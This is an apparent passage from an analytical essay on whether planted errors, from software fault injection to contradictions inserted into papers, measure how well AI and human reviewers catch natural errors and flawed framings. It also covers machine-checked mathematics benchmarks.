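Engineers also plant faults, a practice called fault injection, to find out whether a system keeps working when one of its parts fails. The results mean little unless the injected faults behave like those programmers leave behind. In an experiment published in 2000, Xception, a tool that disturbs a program while it runs, could not imitate about 44% of a set of real software faults.

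Later methods edited the program's executable code instead. *Definition of Software Fault Emulation Operators* (2003) examined a large collection of real faults before setting out its edit rules. It found that a large percentage of the faults fell into well-defined classes, which a small set of rules could imitate closely. Testers who plant errors from a checklist start with the types of error rather than a study of real ones, so they have less reason to think their errors are typical.

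Even an edit that imitates a common mistake may be a poor substitute for the faults that remain in finished software, because those are the faults that the developers' tests missed. *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* (2012) reports more than 3.8 million experiments on three real systems, in which the systems' existing tests consistently caught up to 72% of the injected faults. Faults that easy to catch would rarely survive until release. A fault's location also affected how representative it was. The paper proposes filtering out the unrepresentative faults automatically, much as Xi and colleagues discarded planted errors that a language model could find.

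The same problem affects tests of peer review. Authors and their colleagues usually remove obvious errors before submission. If a tester plants obvious errors in the finished paper, the catch rate will overstate how well reviewers find the errors that usually remain.

### What carries over to prose and proofs

In software, planted errors can stand in for natural ones without resembling them, as long as the same checks catch both. This is encouraging, but software has a reason for this coupling that prose mostly lacks. A software test compares an output with the right answer, so it can catch any fault that makes that output wrong, even a kind nobody has described. A test that checks whether a program makes 6 with the fewest coins will expose the bad algorithm even if the test's writer knows nothing about algorithms.

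A reviewer who reruns a paper's analysis from the raw data can also notice that a number is wrong without knowing why. Someone who checks every step of a proof can reject an invalid step whatever led the author to it, so planting invalid steps is a reasonable way to test that skill. But it doesn't test whether a reviewer would notice that a proof, though valid in every step, proves a different statement from the one the author needed. Petrović and colleagues found the same limit with programs that correctly implement the wrong algorithm.

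Most faults in a paper's ideas produce no wrong output to check. A reviewer can catch a flipped sign by working through an equation, but has to know what matters to patients to see that a medical trial measured the wrong outcome. Careful reviewers may be better at both, but a high score on flipped signs is weak evidence that a reviewer would notice a badly chosen outcome. The coupling rates from software don't strengthen that evidence, because they describe test suites, not reviewers.

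A flawed framing also breaks the assumption of near-correctness. Budd and colleagues apply their method to programs written by competent programmers who understand the task well, and a flawed framing usually means that the author has misunderstood the task. Suppose the museum introduced its cheaper ticket to help people who cannot afford the full price. Age is then the wrong basis for the price, and no small edit to the three lines will fix them, because they contain nothing about what a visitor can afford. The tests also list only ages and prices, so the program would pass them all and could have a perfect mutation score.

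Finally, these studies include only faults that somebody eventually found. Just and colleagues began with 1,179 changes that developers had marked as fixes and kept 357, after removing those they could not compile, reproduce with an automated test or separate from other changes. Their collection also lacks the faults that programmers corrected before recording them, many of which were probably easy to catch. This selection could bias the results in either direction for software as a whole. But few flawed framings would enter the collection, because developers had to agree that a fault was wrong and a failing test had to demonstrate it. The 14% to 18% of software faults that no edit rule could imitate is therefore probably too low an estimate for research papers, where flawed framings are among the errors that matter.

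## AI reviewers on planted and on natural errors

Programmers can run the same tests on planted faults and on recorded natural ones, then compare the results. To do this for an AI reviewer, researchers need papers whose natural errors are already known. Withdrawn papers are a common source. Authors who find a serious mistake in a paper on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work, can withdraw it with a note explaining why, and researchers can use that note as an answer key.

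### Planted contradictions and withdrawn papers

In *Beyond Imitation*, a team at the company Sakana AI tested four AI reviewers on planted and natural errors. For the planted errors, the team made 1,164 altered copies of 257 papers from five AI conferences, with one contradiction in each copy.

At first, the team had GPT-4.1 contradict random sentences. Some of the errors overturned a claim in the abstract, while others changed a minor detail. To grade errors by severity, the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro turn each paper into a network of claims, evidence, methods and experimental details, with links showing which points support which. An error's distance is the number of links between the altered point and the nearest main claim. An error in a main claim has distance 0, and an error in a result that directly supports one has distance 1. The team picked a random point at each distance, and GPT-4.1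 rewrote the paragraph that contained it.

The best reviewer was the team's own system, MLR, in which Claude Sonnet 4 makes notes on a paper in two passes and writes its review in a third. MLR produced four reviews of each copy, and an error counted as caught if any of them identified it. MLR caught 73% of errors at distance 0, 47% at distance 1, 32% at distance 2 and 41% overall. With one review per copy, it caught 61% at distance 0 and 28% overall.

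Distance probably measures how easy an error is to notice as well as how severe it is. Authors tend to repeat their main claims in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, so an error that contradicts a main claim conflicts with several other passages, while an error in a detail that appears only once conflicts with very little. The most serious planted errors may therefore also be the easiest to notice, and there is no reason to expect the same of natural errors.

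The team then gave the reviewers 211 papers that their authors had withdrawn from arXiv. An AI judge compared each review with the author's retraction note. The review had to identify exactly the same problem under strict grading, but a similar one was enough under lenient grading.

| Reviewer | Planted, all | Planted, distance 0 | Withdrawn, lenient | Withdrawn, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLR | 41.0% | 73.4% | 26.1% | 16.1% |
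| AI Reviewer | 6.5% | 11.2% | 13.7% | 9.0% |
| LLM-Review | 6.4% | 14.6% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| AgentReview | 6.0% | 14.8% | 18.5% | 5.7% |

Under lenient grading, AI Reviewer and AgentReview did better on the withdrawn papers than on the planted errors, even those at distance 0, and only MLR did much worse. These figures don't support the statement in *Beyond Imitation* that all four reviewers did worse on real mistakes.

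### How much of the drop is real

The gap between MLR's 73% on planted errors and its 26% or 16% on natural ones is partly an artefact. The 73% covers only the easiest planted errors, while the lower figures cover all the natural ones. The lower figures may also come from one review per paper rather than four, because the judge's instructions for withdrawn papers have a slot for only one. With a single review, MLR caught 28% of all the planted errors, hardly more than the lenient 26%. But an error that makes an author withdraw a paper is usually serious, so planted contradictions of a main claim are probably the fairer comparison. MLR caught 61% of those with one review, more than twice the lenient figure.

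The papers also differed in field, since the planted errors were all in AI papers, while half of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics. On the 31 withdrawn papers in computer science, MLR scored 35% under lenient grading and 16% under strict grading. The change of field may explain some of the drop under lenient grading, but there is no sign in this small sample that it matters under strict grading. MLR's lenient score was also lower on longer withdrawn papers. It was 32% on those of up to ten pages, the usual length of the conference papers MLR was built for, and 14% on those of 21 to 30 pages.

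Retraction notes are often vague. One gives only "a flaw in Lemma 9" as the reason for withdrawal. MLR's review had criticized the paper for not convincingly establishing Lemmas 7 and 9, and had singled out the intricate algorithm in Lemma 9. The strict judge gave it no credit. The review identified the right lemma but did not make clear whether it was false or just badly explained. Strict grading probably underestimates the catch rate, and lenient grading probably overestimates it. Neither would give a reviewer credit for finding a different fatal error that the author never noticed.

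Planted errors were easier to judge because the judge had both the original paragraph and the altered one. It still missed about 13% of the correct detections in a sample of 50 reviews, so the planted catch rates may be slightly too low.

Finally, the planted errors may have been easier to find. Human raters judged that 34% of the 50 they read did not flow naturally from the surrounding text, and a reviewer can notice a sentence that doesn't fit without understanding the subject. Even a well-written contradiction can be found by comparing it with the passages it contradicts, whereas a false lemma may agree with everything else in the paper because the author believed it and built on it.

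### Errors that authors have admitted

In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) assembled SPOT, a smaller and more carefully checked set of natural errors. It contains 91 errors from 83 papers in ten fields, each serious enough to lead to a published correction or a retraction. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, caught 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported were on the list. Gemini 2.5 Pro came next. It caught 10.1%, and 3.1% of the errors it reported were on the list.

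The 6.1% depends on the list being complete, because any reported error that is not on it counts as a false alarm. Son and colleagues defend this assumption with two case studies, in which experts examined the models' unlisted reports and found only one that was probably genuine, a surface area in the wrong unit. But two papers is a small sample, and other evidence suggests that published papers contain more mistakes than SPOT lists. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 AI papers, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them (83%), or more than four per paper. The researchers classed 86 of the confirmed mistakes as substantive. SPOT lists only about one error per paper, so some of the false alarms may be correct.

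*To Err Is Human* measured its checker's catch rate on planted errors because nobody knows how many natural mistakes the 60 papers contain. The checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. If it also found 60% of the natural ones, the papers would contain about 440 mistakes in total. That estimate depends on the disputed assumption that the checker catches planted and natural errors at the same rate.

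Newer models do much better on some of SPOT's errors. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* that Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 16 of 29 of these errors (55.2%). Google's tool, PAT, which splits a paper into segments, examines each one closely and merges the findings, caught 26 (89.7%).

Jayaram and colleagues list o3's 21.1% next to these results but warn that the figures are not directly comparable. Their 29 errors were all in the equations and proofs of mathematics and computer science papers. This was already o3's best category in SPOT. Given four attempts, it caught 62.6% of the equation and proof errors but none of the duplicated figures. Their grader also accepted any description logically equivalent to the listed error. PAT can also search the web, where retraction notes are public, and *Beyond Imitation* switched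 off its literature search for that reason. Even with these differences, AI reviewers have clearly become far better at finding natural errors in proofs.

### What the filters remove

SPOT's errors are natural but not a random sample of natural errors. Son and colleagues began with retraction notes and comments from PubPeer, a website where readers criticize published papers. They used GPT-4o to keep only complaints that identified a specific section, figure, equation or table, which left about 27,000. They then dropped complaints that could not be confirmed from the paper itself, along with older papers that the models might have seen in training, which left 273. Finally, they kept only errors that the papers' authors had admitted, and human annotators checked that each was identifiable from the paper alone.

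These are good rules for making an answer key, but they resemble the conditions for planting an error, so they also exclude many flawed framings and omissions.

The final list contains 37 errors in equations or proofs, 27 duplicated figures, 18 inconsistencies in data, 4 statistical errors and 3 mislabelled materials. Only two of the 91 errors concern the experimental setup, which includes missing controls and misreported protocols. Some of the errors in proofs are conceptual. In one mathematics paper, a gap in the core arguments invalidated most of the results, and both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro criticized only the one section the gap did not affect. But no category covers a badly chosen question or an unsuitable measure.

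The counts don't show how common each kind of natural error is, partly because the team removed many duplicated figures so they wouldn't dominate the list. They do show that using natural errors instead of planted ones doesn't automatically fill the gaps in a test. A reviewer could catch every error in SPOT and still be poor at judging whether an experiment measures the right thing.

Questions about databases avoid some of these filters because each question in a standard collection has a reference answer. A researcher can therefore identify a wrong answer even if nobody has located or admitted the mistake behind it. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, studied a confidence score that their company attaches to answers to database questions. The score's designers had listed the failures they expected, such as a query that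 names a nonexistent table, and built checks for them.

On 1,534 questions, the score only weakly distinguished GPT-5.1's right answers from its wrong ones. It would rate a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Venkat and Anjali explain that the most worrying failure is a valid query that answers a different question than the user asked. In their example, a query counts the sites in one state using the location column and returns 2 instead of 213, because the organization stopped filling in that column years ago. A check for broken queries finds nothing wrong, since every table and column exists and the arithmetic is correct.

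### OpenAI's early comparison

In *Beyond Imitation*, the natural errors were probably harder than the planted ones, but an earlier study found the opposite. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a critic to find bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors planted subtle bugs by hand and checked that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. The team compared these with natural bugs that contractors had noticed while rating ChatGPT's answers. The natural bugs were less severe and easier for people to find, which is unsurprising because people had already found them all. Whether planted errors are harder than natural ones therefore depends on how researchers collect both.

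The AI critics did better than human reviewers on both sets, but their lead was smaller on natural bugs. Contractors preferred the AI critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on natural ones.

Planted bugs were also useful for training, and made up most of the training material for the finished critic, CriticGPT. On natural bugs, CriticGPT still had a higher catch rate and fewer false alarms than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. Critics that McAleese and colleagues trained without planted bugs did much worse on both planted and natural bugs.

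The team also tried CriticGPT on answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. Where CriticGPT flagged a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. This is fairly strong evidence that training on planted errors can help a critic find natural errors that nobody has recorded. Persuasion may account for some of the difference, though, because critiques can also describe bugs that don't exist and mislead readers.

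McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their planted bugs were distributed quite differently from ChatGPT's natural errors. They also note that they did not investigate complex bugs, which in real software can spread across many lines and be hard to locate or explain. CriticGPT comments on quoted passages, a format better suited to errors in a particular line than to flaws in the overall design.

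### Planting errors that match the natural ones

If planted errors are unrepresentative, an obvious remedy is to make them more like natural ones. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) did this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They wanted to teach small language models to notice and correct their own mistakes while multiplying four-digit numbers or solving 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. The conditions were unusually favourable because a program can check every step of these tasks.

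The team studied the mistakes such models make and wrote a program to plant similar ones, such as forgetting to carry a digit. A fifth of the training examples contained planted errors, each followed by a statement that the step was wrong and then by the correct step.

To test how well the planted errors covered the natural ones, the team collected 100 multiplication errors from each of three models. For each error, the program generated 10,000 wrong versions of the same step. These included the model's exact error in 95%, 99% and 96% of cases, respectively, which is nearly perfect coverage by the standards of peer review tests.

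The training worked well on planted errors but not on natural ones, which came from copies of the same models trained only on correct solutions. In multiplication, Google's Gemma model recognized 83% of planted errors and 20% of natural ones. Alibaba's Qwen model recognized 100% of planted errors and 78% of natural ones, but it corrected only 40% of the natural errors, compared with 99% of the planted ones. Its output sometimes flagged a mistake and then repeated the same wrong step. In Sudoku, Qwen's recognition rate fell from 94% on planted errors to 8% on natural ones.

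Gemma's multiplication result shows that the coverage formula can fail even when almost all natural errors are of covered kinds. With a score of 0.83 and an uncovered share of 0.01, the bounds given earlier would put the true catch rate between 0.82 and 0.83, but it was 0.20. The bounds assume that a reviewer catches natural errors of the covered kinds as often as planted ones, and Gemma caught them far less often.

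Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to context, which can make the same wrong digit easy to notice in one calculation and hard to notice in another. Their program plants errors at random, usually at steps the model would have got right, so the errors stand out. A natural error occurs at a step where the model already found the wrong answer plausible, so the model is likely to accept it again.

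These models are much smaller than the ones that review papers, and the study trained them to correct themselves rather than testing them as reviewers of other people's work. Its findings apply most directly when a reviewer shares the author's weaknesses, as when an AI model reviews a paper it wrote. Human specialists who share an assumption with the author may have a similar problem. In either case, a tester who plants errors in random places will probably overestimate the catch rate.

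Planted errors do not have to look artificial. In *CORRECT*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted failures in the logs of AI agents working in teams. They matched each successful log with the most similar human-annotated real failure and had GPT-5 adapt that failure to the log. Four experts then spent over 120 hours examining an equal mix of planted and genuine failures. They judged 47.1% of the planted failures to be genuine, compared with 42.3% of the genuine ones.

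A planted error that looks genuine may still be easier to find than a real one. Yu and colleagues also built a diagnostic system that gives a model descriptions of similar past failures. With one small model, the system raised the share of failures located to within one step by 17 to 20 percentage points on planted failures, but only 4 to 7 points on two sets of real ones. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough. One possible reason for the gap is that the planted failures all derive from a small set of real examples and resemble each other more than real failures do, which would help a system that looks for familiar patterns.

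Results on planted and natural errors agree best when the errors are small and local. *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* (2025) used a language model to generate realistic errors in four data tables and ran three error-detection programs on them. In nearly every case, the programs performed about as well on the generated errors as on real ones. But a wrong table entry is confined to one cell, so it is much easier to imitate than a mistaken argument.

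### Whether the ranking carries over

An inflated score can still be used to choose between reviewers if it ranks them correctly. In *Beyond Imitation*, MLR came first on both planted errors and withdrawn papers. But the other three reviewers were within one percentage point of each other on planted errors, while their lenient scores on withdrawn papers ranged from 5% to 18%. The planted test identified the best reviewer but was not useful for ranking the other three.

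Planted tests can also expose very weak reviewers. Zubeldia and colleagues tested two openly available models that their developers had tuned for reviewing machine-learning papers. Neither caught more than 3% of the planted errors, even in that field, while the best systems caught most of the subtle ones. Both models are probably poor at finding natural errors too. Rankings can also stay the same across subjects, at least for planted errors. Xi and colleagues found the same order of models when they repeated their test on papers from outside machine learning.

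In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran six models in the same reviewing system, OpenAIReview, which reads a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary. One test measured the share of planted errors each model caught. The other used pairs of real conference papers, one stronger and one weaker as judged by citations, awards or reviewers' scores, and checked whether the system made more comments on the weaker paper. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

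| Model | Planted errors caught | Weaker paper got more comments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.1% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.8% | 60% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 52.6% | 80% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 45.4% | 62% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 33.0% | 61% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first on both planted errors and real papers, but the rankings of the other models only partly agree. DeepSeek's model falls from third on planted errors to last on real papers, while Grok rises from fourth to second. The rank correlation is about 0.54, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation. With six models and wide margins of error, this is weak evidence that rankings on planted errors carry over to real papers. Citations and awards are also poor proxies for the number of errors in a paper, so some of the disagreement may come from the measure rather than the reviewers.

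A change of reviewing system can help a model catch planted errors but make it worse at picking out the weaker paper. When Nguyen and colleagues gave DeepSeek's model a single prompt, it caught 31.0% of the planted errors and picked out the weaker paper with 80% accuracy. In OpenAIReview, the same model caught 55.8% of the planted errors, but its accuracy in picking out the weaker paper was only 60%. It made about four comments per paper with the single prompt and about thirteen in OpenAIReview. The additional comments caught more planted errors, but they were spread almost evenly between strong and weak papers.

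## Flawed framings and attempts to plant them

### The right answer to the wrong problem

Statistics students learn about two kinds of error: finding an effect that does not exist, and missing one that does. Kimball (1957), in *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, added a third, "the error committed by giving the right answer to the wrong problem". Most flawed framings fit this definition. Because the answer is right, checking the calculations will not reveal the error.

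Kimball took his examples from real consultations. In one, a geneticist wanted to know whether gamma rays or neutrons cause more mutations. He exposed organisms to several doses of each and recorded how often mutations occurred. Earlier experiments had shown that mutations increase linearly with dose, so he asked a newly qualified statistician to fit a line to each set of results and test whether the slopes differed. He mentioned that about 7% of the neutron dose was really gamma rays, and that he had corrected for this. The statistician fitted both lines and ran the test without arithmetic errors.

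The geneticist had made his correction by reducing each neutron dose by 7%. This took the gamma rays out of the dose but left the mutations they had caused in the results. If one unit of gamma rays adds *g* to the mutation rate and one unit of neutrons adds *n*, a total dose *w* adds

0.93*w* × *n* + 0.07*w* × *g*

Dividing by the corrected dose, 0.93*w*, gives the slope of the fitted line:

*n* + 0.075 × *g*

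The geneticist wanted to estimate *n*. If the two kinds of radiation were equally damaging, neutrons would have seemed 7.5% worse. The remedy was to estimate *g* and *n* together, using the data from both experiments.

A reviewer who recomputed both lines would have found nothing wrong. But once someone explains the mistake, nobody would dispute that it is one, and a tester could plant it in another paper by rewriting part of the methods and results.

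Other framings remain open to dispute. Hand (1994), in *Deconstructing Statistical Questions*, describes a trial of two antibiotics for stomach ulcers that supports two different analyses. In the trial, 11 patients on each drug dropped out because of side effects.

| Patients counted | Recovered on drug 1 | Recovered on drug 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only those who stayed in the trial | 11 of 18 (61%) | 13 of 15 (87%) |
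| Everyone, with dropouts as failures | 11 of 29 (38%) | 13 of 26 (50%) |

The first row shows how well each drug works in people who can tolerate it. The second shows how well each drug works when prescribed, given that some patients will stop taking it. Drug 2 does better in both rows. But if its side effects had made 25 patients drop out instead of 11, it would have cured 13 of 40 (33%), and drug 1 would have done better in the second row.

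Hand argues that neither question is wrong in itself. A paper that reports only the first row has a flawed framing if its readers are doctors choosing what to prescribe, but not if they are researchers asking whether the drug acts on ulcers. A tester who swapped one analysis for the other would have to decide what the paper was for before listing the change as an error.

The magazine Significance repeats a remark attributed to the statistician George Box that distinguishes a big approximation from a small one. The big one is replacing the real problem with one that statistics can handle, and the small one is made in solving the replacement problem. Someone who checks a paper's calculations checks only the small one.

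*On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind* (Mitroff and Featheringham, 1974) defines this error as a probability, the chance that someone has solved a different problem from the one that needed solving. Estimating that probability would require a collection of studies for which the right problem is known. Any such collection would probably be far from complete. Kimball noted that errors of this kind become known only when someone corrects them, and guessed that for each one there are many that nobody discovers.

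### Conceptual errors in recent tests

Nguyen and colleagues tried to plant conceptual errors alongside ordinary slips. They used four types of error and 74 papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the errors, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 filtered them. The table gives catch rates on the 24 papers that the strongest models reviewed. The first two columns of results are for GPT-5.5, once inside OpenAIReview, a system that reviews papers passage by passage, and once with a single prompt. Reviewer3 is a commercial product.

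| Type of error | Example | OpenAIReview | Single prompt | Reviewer3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Reversing cause and effect | 85.2% | 67.0% | 35.4% |
| False claim | Dropping a condition from a theorem | 83.3% | 67.0% | 28.1% |
| Reasoning in a proof | Leaving out a case | 70.0% | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Local mathematics | Flipping a sign | 47.3% | 45.8% | 18.8% |

At face value, these results are encouraging about conceptual errors. The best system caught far more errors in experimental design and interpretation than wrong signs and subscripts.

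The order does not always hold, however. In the astrophysics half of the test by Zubeldia and colleagues, GPT-5.5 did better on numerical and mathematical errors than on "general" ones. The order also seemed to reverse when Nguyen and colleagues ran four cheaper models in OpenAIReview on all 74 papers. These models caught about 56% of local mathematical errors and 48.5% of experimental ones. But this breakdown must leave out some missed errors, because the models' overall catch rate was 45%, lower than their rate for any single type. If most of the omitted errors were mathematical, the order may not have reversed at all.

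Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, concentrated on the reasoning that leads from a paper's results to its claims. In their model of a sound paper, the method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support an overall finding. They had GPT-4o-mini extract this structure from 133 AI papers and then damage it in one of three places:

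- **Finding:** the model turned a correlation into a cause, reversed cause and effect, or removed a condition.
- **Conclusion:** the model added an invented result. In one paper, it followed a reported 5% improvement with an even greater one of 7%.
- **Result:** the model weakened or negated a result that a conclusion relied on, for example by changing a score from 0.907 to 0.807.

One study planted errors in the reasoning of papers and compared reviews of the damaged and original versions on the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive statements and the overall score. It did not check whether a review mentioned the planted error. As a control, it made harmless changes to other copies, such as switching between American and British spelling. None of the 12 AI reviewers responded significantly more to the damaged reasoning than to the harmless changes.

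Dycke and Gurevych checked that their method could detect a response by writing artificial reviews that mentioned the error and gave a lower score, and these did differ significantly. But the real reviewers' output varied a lot even after harmless changes, so the method could have missed one relevant remark in a long review. The models were also weaker than current ones, with GPT-4.1 among the strongest.

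In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) counted mentions of the errors directly, using 115 of the damaged papers with one error in each. Their own system keeps a log of a paper's claims, marks each one as supported, weak or invalid as it reads further, and bases the review on the log. It ran on a small model with 8 billion parameters and did best, listing 27% of the errors among the papers' weaknesses. The best rival, on a model about fifty times larger, listed 21%.

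The gap between 27% and 85% does not show that one set of errors is harder than the other, because GPT-5.5 is a much stronger model than the ones Fang and colleagues tested. Nguyen and colleagues also planted far more errors, with a median of 46 per paper.

Dycke and Gurevych acknowledge that the errors they planted probably differ from the mix in real papers. They argue that a reviewer who doesn't respond to planted errors will also fail on real papers, and that one who does respond may still fail. The first claim is too strong, because some natural errors are more glaring than planted ones, as McAleese and colleagues found with bugs in code. The second claim is safer, and it also applies to the 85%.

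### Can reviewers find these errors by looking for contradictions?

A planted conceptual error usually sits in one passage of an otherwise sound paper, so a reviewer can find it by noticing that the passage conflicts with the rest. An author with a flawed framing builds the whole paper on it, so the passages are consistent with each other. If this difference explains the high scores on planted errors, those scores measure how well reviewers check consistency and are poor evidence of whether they can detect flawed framings.

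How testers choose errors fits this explanation. For each edit, Nguyen and colleagues' program searched the rest of the paper for related passages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then kept the edit only if it contradicted something in the paper or introduced a flaw evident from the altered text alone, such as selecting results after seeing them. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) defines a planted logical error as a statement that has been reversed while the statements supporting the original remain elsewhere in the paper. In its example, a paper says the researchers trained and evaluated a model on the same data, but the setup section still describes separate sets. The planted errors in *Beyond Imitation* were also all contradictions.

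Testers have a good reason for this rule, because it is hard to prove that an edit is an error without a contradiction. One of Nguyen's team inspected 40 of the planted errors by hand and judged 33 valid, 2 not errors and 5 ambiguous. Some of the doubtful ones were claims that the paper didn't support, but nobody could show they were false because no identifiable passage contradicted them.

The design of OpenAIReview provides more direct evidence. Its running summary of the paper makes it well suited to finding contradictions. Compared with a single prompt to the same model, it caught 18 percentage points more of the experimental errors and 16 points more of the false claims, but less than 2 points more of the local mathematical errors. OpenAIReview also makes more comments than a single prompt, but if that were the whole reason, its catch rate on mathematical errors should have risen more.

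Fang and colleagues examined 150 errors that their system had missed, 50 from each of the three places. The hardest of the missed errors in findings were 12 that reversed cause and effect. The system touched on only three of these, and vaguely. Fang and colleagues explain that "A causes B" and "B causes A" can both sound plausible in context, so a reviewer has to work out from the design of the experiment which one the evidence supports. By contrast, Nguyen and colleagues give an example of reversed causality, in which a lower variance causes the sample size to increase, that a reader can reject without looking at the experiment.

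Their example of p-hacking is similarly easy. P-hacking means trying several analyses and reporting whichever gives the most favourable result. In the example, the authors state that they repeated an experiment with different random seeds and report the strongest run, so a reviewer only has to recognize the admission. Real p-hackers usually describe the chosen run as if it were the only one, so the paper is consistent and a reviewer sees nothing suspicious.

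Contradictions don't fully explain which errors get caught. Nguyen and colleagues also required local mathematical errors to conflict with the rest of the paper, yet GPT-5.5 caught fewer than half of them. A single symbol may be easier to overlook than a sentence, and some of the experimental errors were obvious on their own.

A contradiction also doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will report the error. Fang and colleagues' system missed about half of the undetected errors in results without having compared the altered value with the relevant table or figure. It had logged 44% of the missed errors in conclusions but left them out of the review in favour of other weaknesses. The 27% therefore depends partly on which of the logged problems the system included in its review.

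The explanation is better supported for flawed framings than for conceptual errors in general. Authors who exaggerate their findings contradict their own results, and consistency checking can catch that in a real paper as well as in an altered one. A cleaner experiment would plant the same flaw in two versions of a paper. The first would contain it in a single passage, and the second would contain it throughout, with the methods, results and conclusions rewritten to match. If reviewers depend on contradictions, they should catch the flaw far less often in the second version. Dycke and Gurevych partly did this by carrying each change through to linked passages, with an average of about 2.6 edits per paper, but they deliberately left a mismatch between the claims and the evidence.

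Nguyen and colleagues give another reason to distrust high scores. Language models wrote the errors, filtered them and reviewed the papers, and models may share ideas about what a mistake looks like. If so, the planted errors could be unusually easy for AI reviewers to notice, and the catch rate would overstate how well they find the errors that human experts care about. The hand inspection does not settle this, because it tested only whether the errors were genuine, not whether they were typical. However, a model does not necessarily find its own errors easiest to catch. In the test by Xi and colleagues, GPT-5 caught fewer of its own errors than of Gemini's, although it had also filtered its own more strictly.

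### Who questions the framing

Nguyen and colleagues compared the official human reviews of 70 unaltered conference papers with comments from three AI systems. They grouped the comments automatically by wording, then merged the groups by hand into five topics. Humans wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, a topic that includes novelty. On each of the other four topics, which included experiments and mathematics, humans wrote between 32% and 39%. The human reviewers also raised about nine concerns per paper that none of the AI systems mentioned, on matters such as scope, novelty and motivation.

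This suggests that human reviewers think more about framing, but the comparison is biased in their favour. OpenAIReview writes an overall assessment of each paper as well as comments on particular passages. The study excluded the overall assessments, which may well have contained an AI system's objections to the research question. Many paper-level comments, such as a complaint that a method combines two existing models, also concern a paper's merit rather than an error. Nobody checked whether the human comments were correct, so the 80% is a share of comments and not a catch rate.

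In the planted half of the same study, a reviewer got credit for finding an error only if a comment quoted roughly the altered text and explained the fault. A reviewer who wrote that the whole experiment measured the wrong thing, without quoting the altered text, would have scored nothing. That rule is reasonable for errors planted in particular passages, but it excludes the type of comment humans mostly wrote.

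There is also some evidence that human reviewers seldom question the beliefs behind a study, which Arthur calls its mental model. He rated the reviews that 45 reviewers wrote of 12 *BMJ* articles, and scored them much lower on errors in the mental model than on errors within the study. A set of reviews scored well on the mental model if, for example, the reviewers recognized the need for outcomes that do not depend on the model, such as illness or death from any cause. Without such an outcome, a study can become circular. If doctors define a disease by a blood marker and then judge a drug by the same marker, the drug can succeed without making anyone healthier.

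Arthur rated whether the reviews raised such questions, but nobody established that any of the 12 articles rested on a false belief. A low score could therefore mean that the reviewers overlooked a problem or that there was no problem to raise. The sample also contains only articles that the *BMJ* published, so it excludes any case where a reviewer's objection to a framing persuaded the journal to reject the manuscript.

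A reviewer's training may matter as much as whether the reviewer is human. *Problem Defining and the Consulting Process* describes how consultants tend to define a client's problem in terms of their own speciality. An industrial engineer, for instance, would trace an organization's troubles to the flow of materials or to how people and machines work together. Journals usually choose reviewers from the author's own field, so the people best able to check a paper's details may also be the most likely to share its framing.

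### Misstated problems in machine-checked mathematics

In mathematics, faulty steps can be separated much more cleanly from a faulty question. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or an AI system writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Barring bugs in Lean itself, the kernel is like a reviewer that catches every invalid step. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one such bug, which Lean's developers have patched. Even without such bugs, the kernel cannot check whether the formal statement expresses what people meant.

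*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses this kind of checking to test AI systems on 68 conjectures that were unsolved in August 2026. Most came from Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician who posed hundreds of problems. An AI system has to prove or disprove a trusted Lean version of each conjecture. A checking program rejects any proof whose statement differs from the trusted copy, or that redefines a term the statement depends on, so a system cannot pass by proving an easier theorem that looks similar.

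The trusted copy depends on human judgement. Software translated 18 of the conjectures into Lean, and Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, checked each translation for faithfulness. Where a problem was too imprecise to have a single meaning, the benchmark uses the version that seemed closest to the problem's spirit.

These choices can determine whether a problem counts as solved. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI system worked through 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and settled nine, which came from seven problems. They consider only four of the seven unambiguously resolved. One of the others used the word "density", which has several technical meanings. The system disproved the claim for one meaning and proved it for another, and the claim remains open for a third. For another problem, the system settled only a variant.

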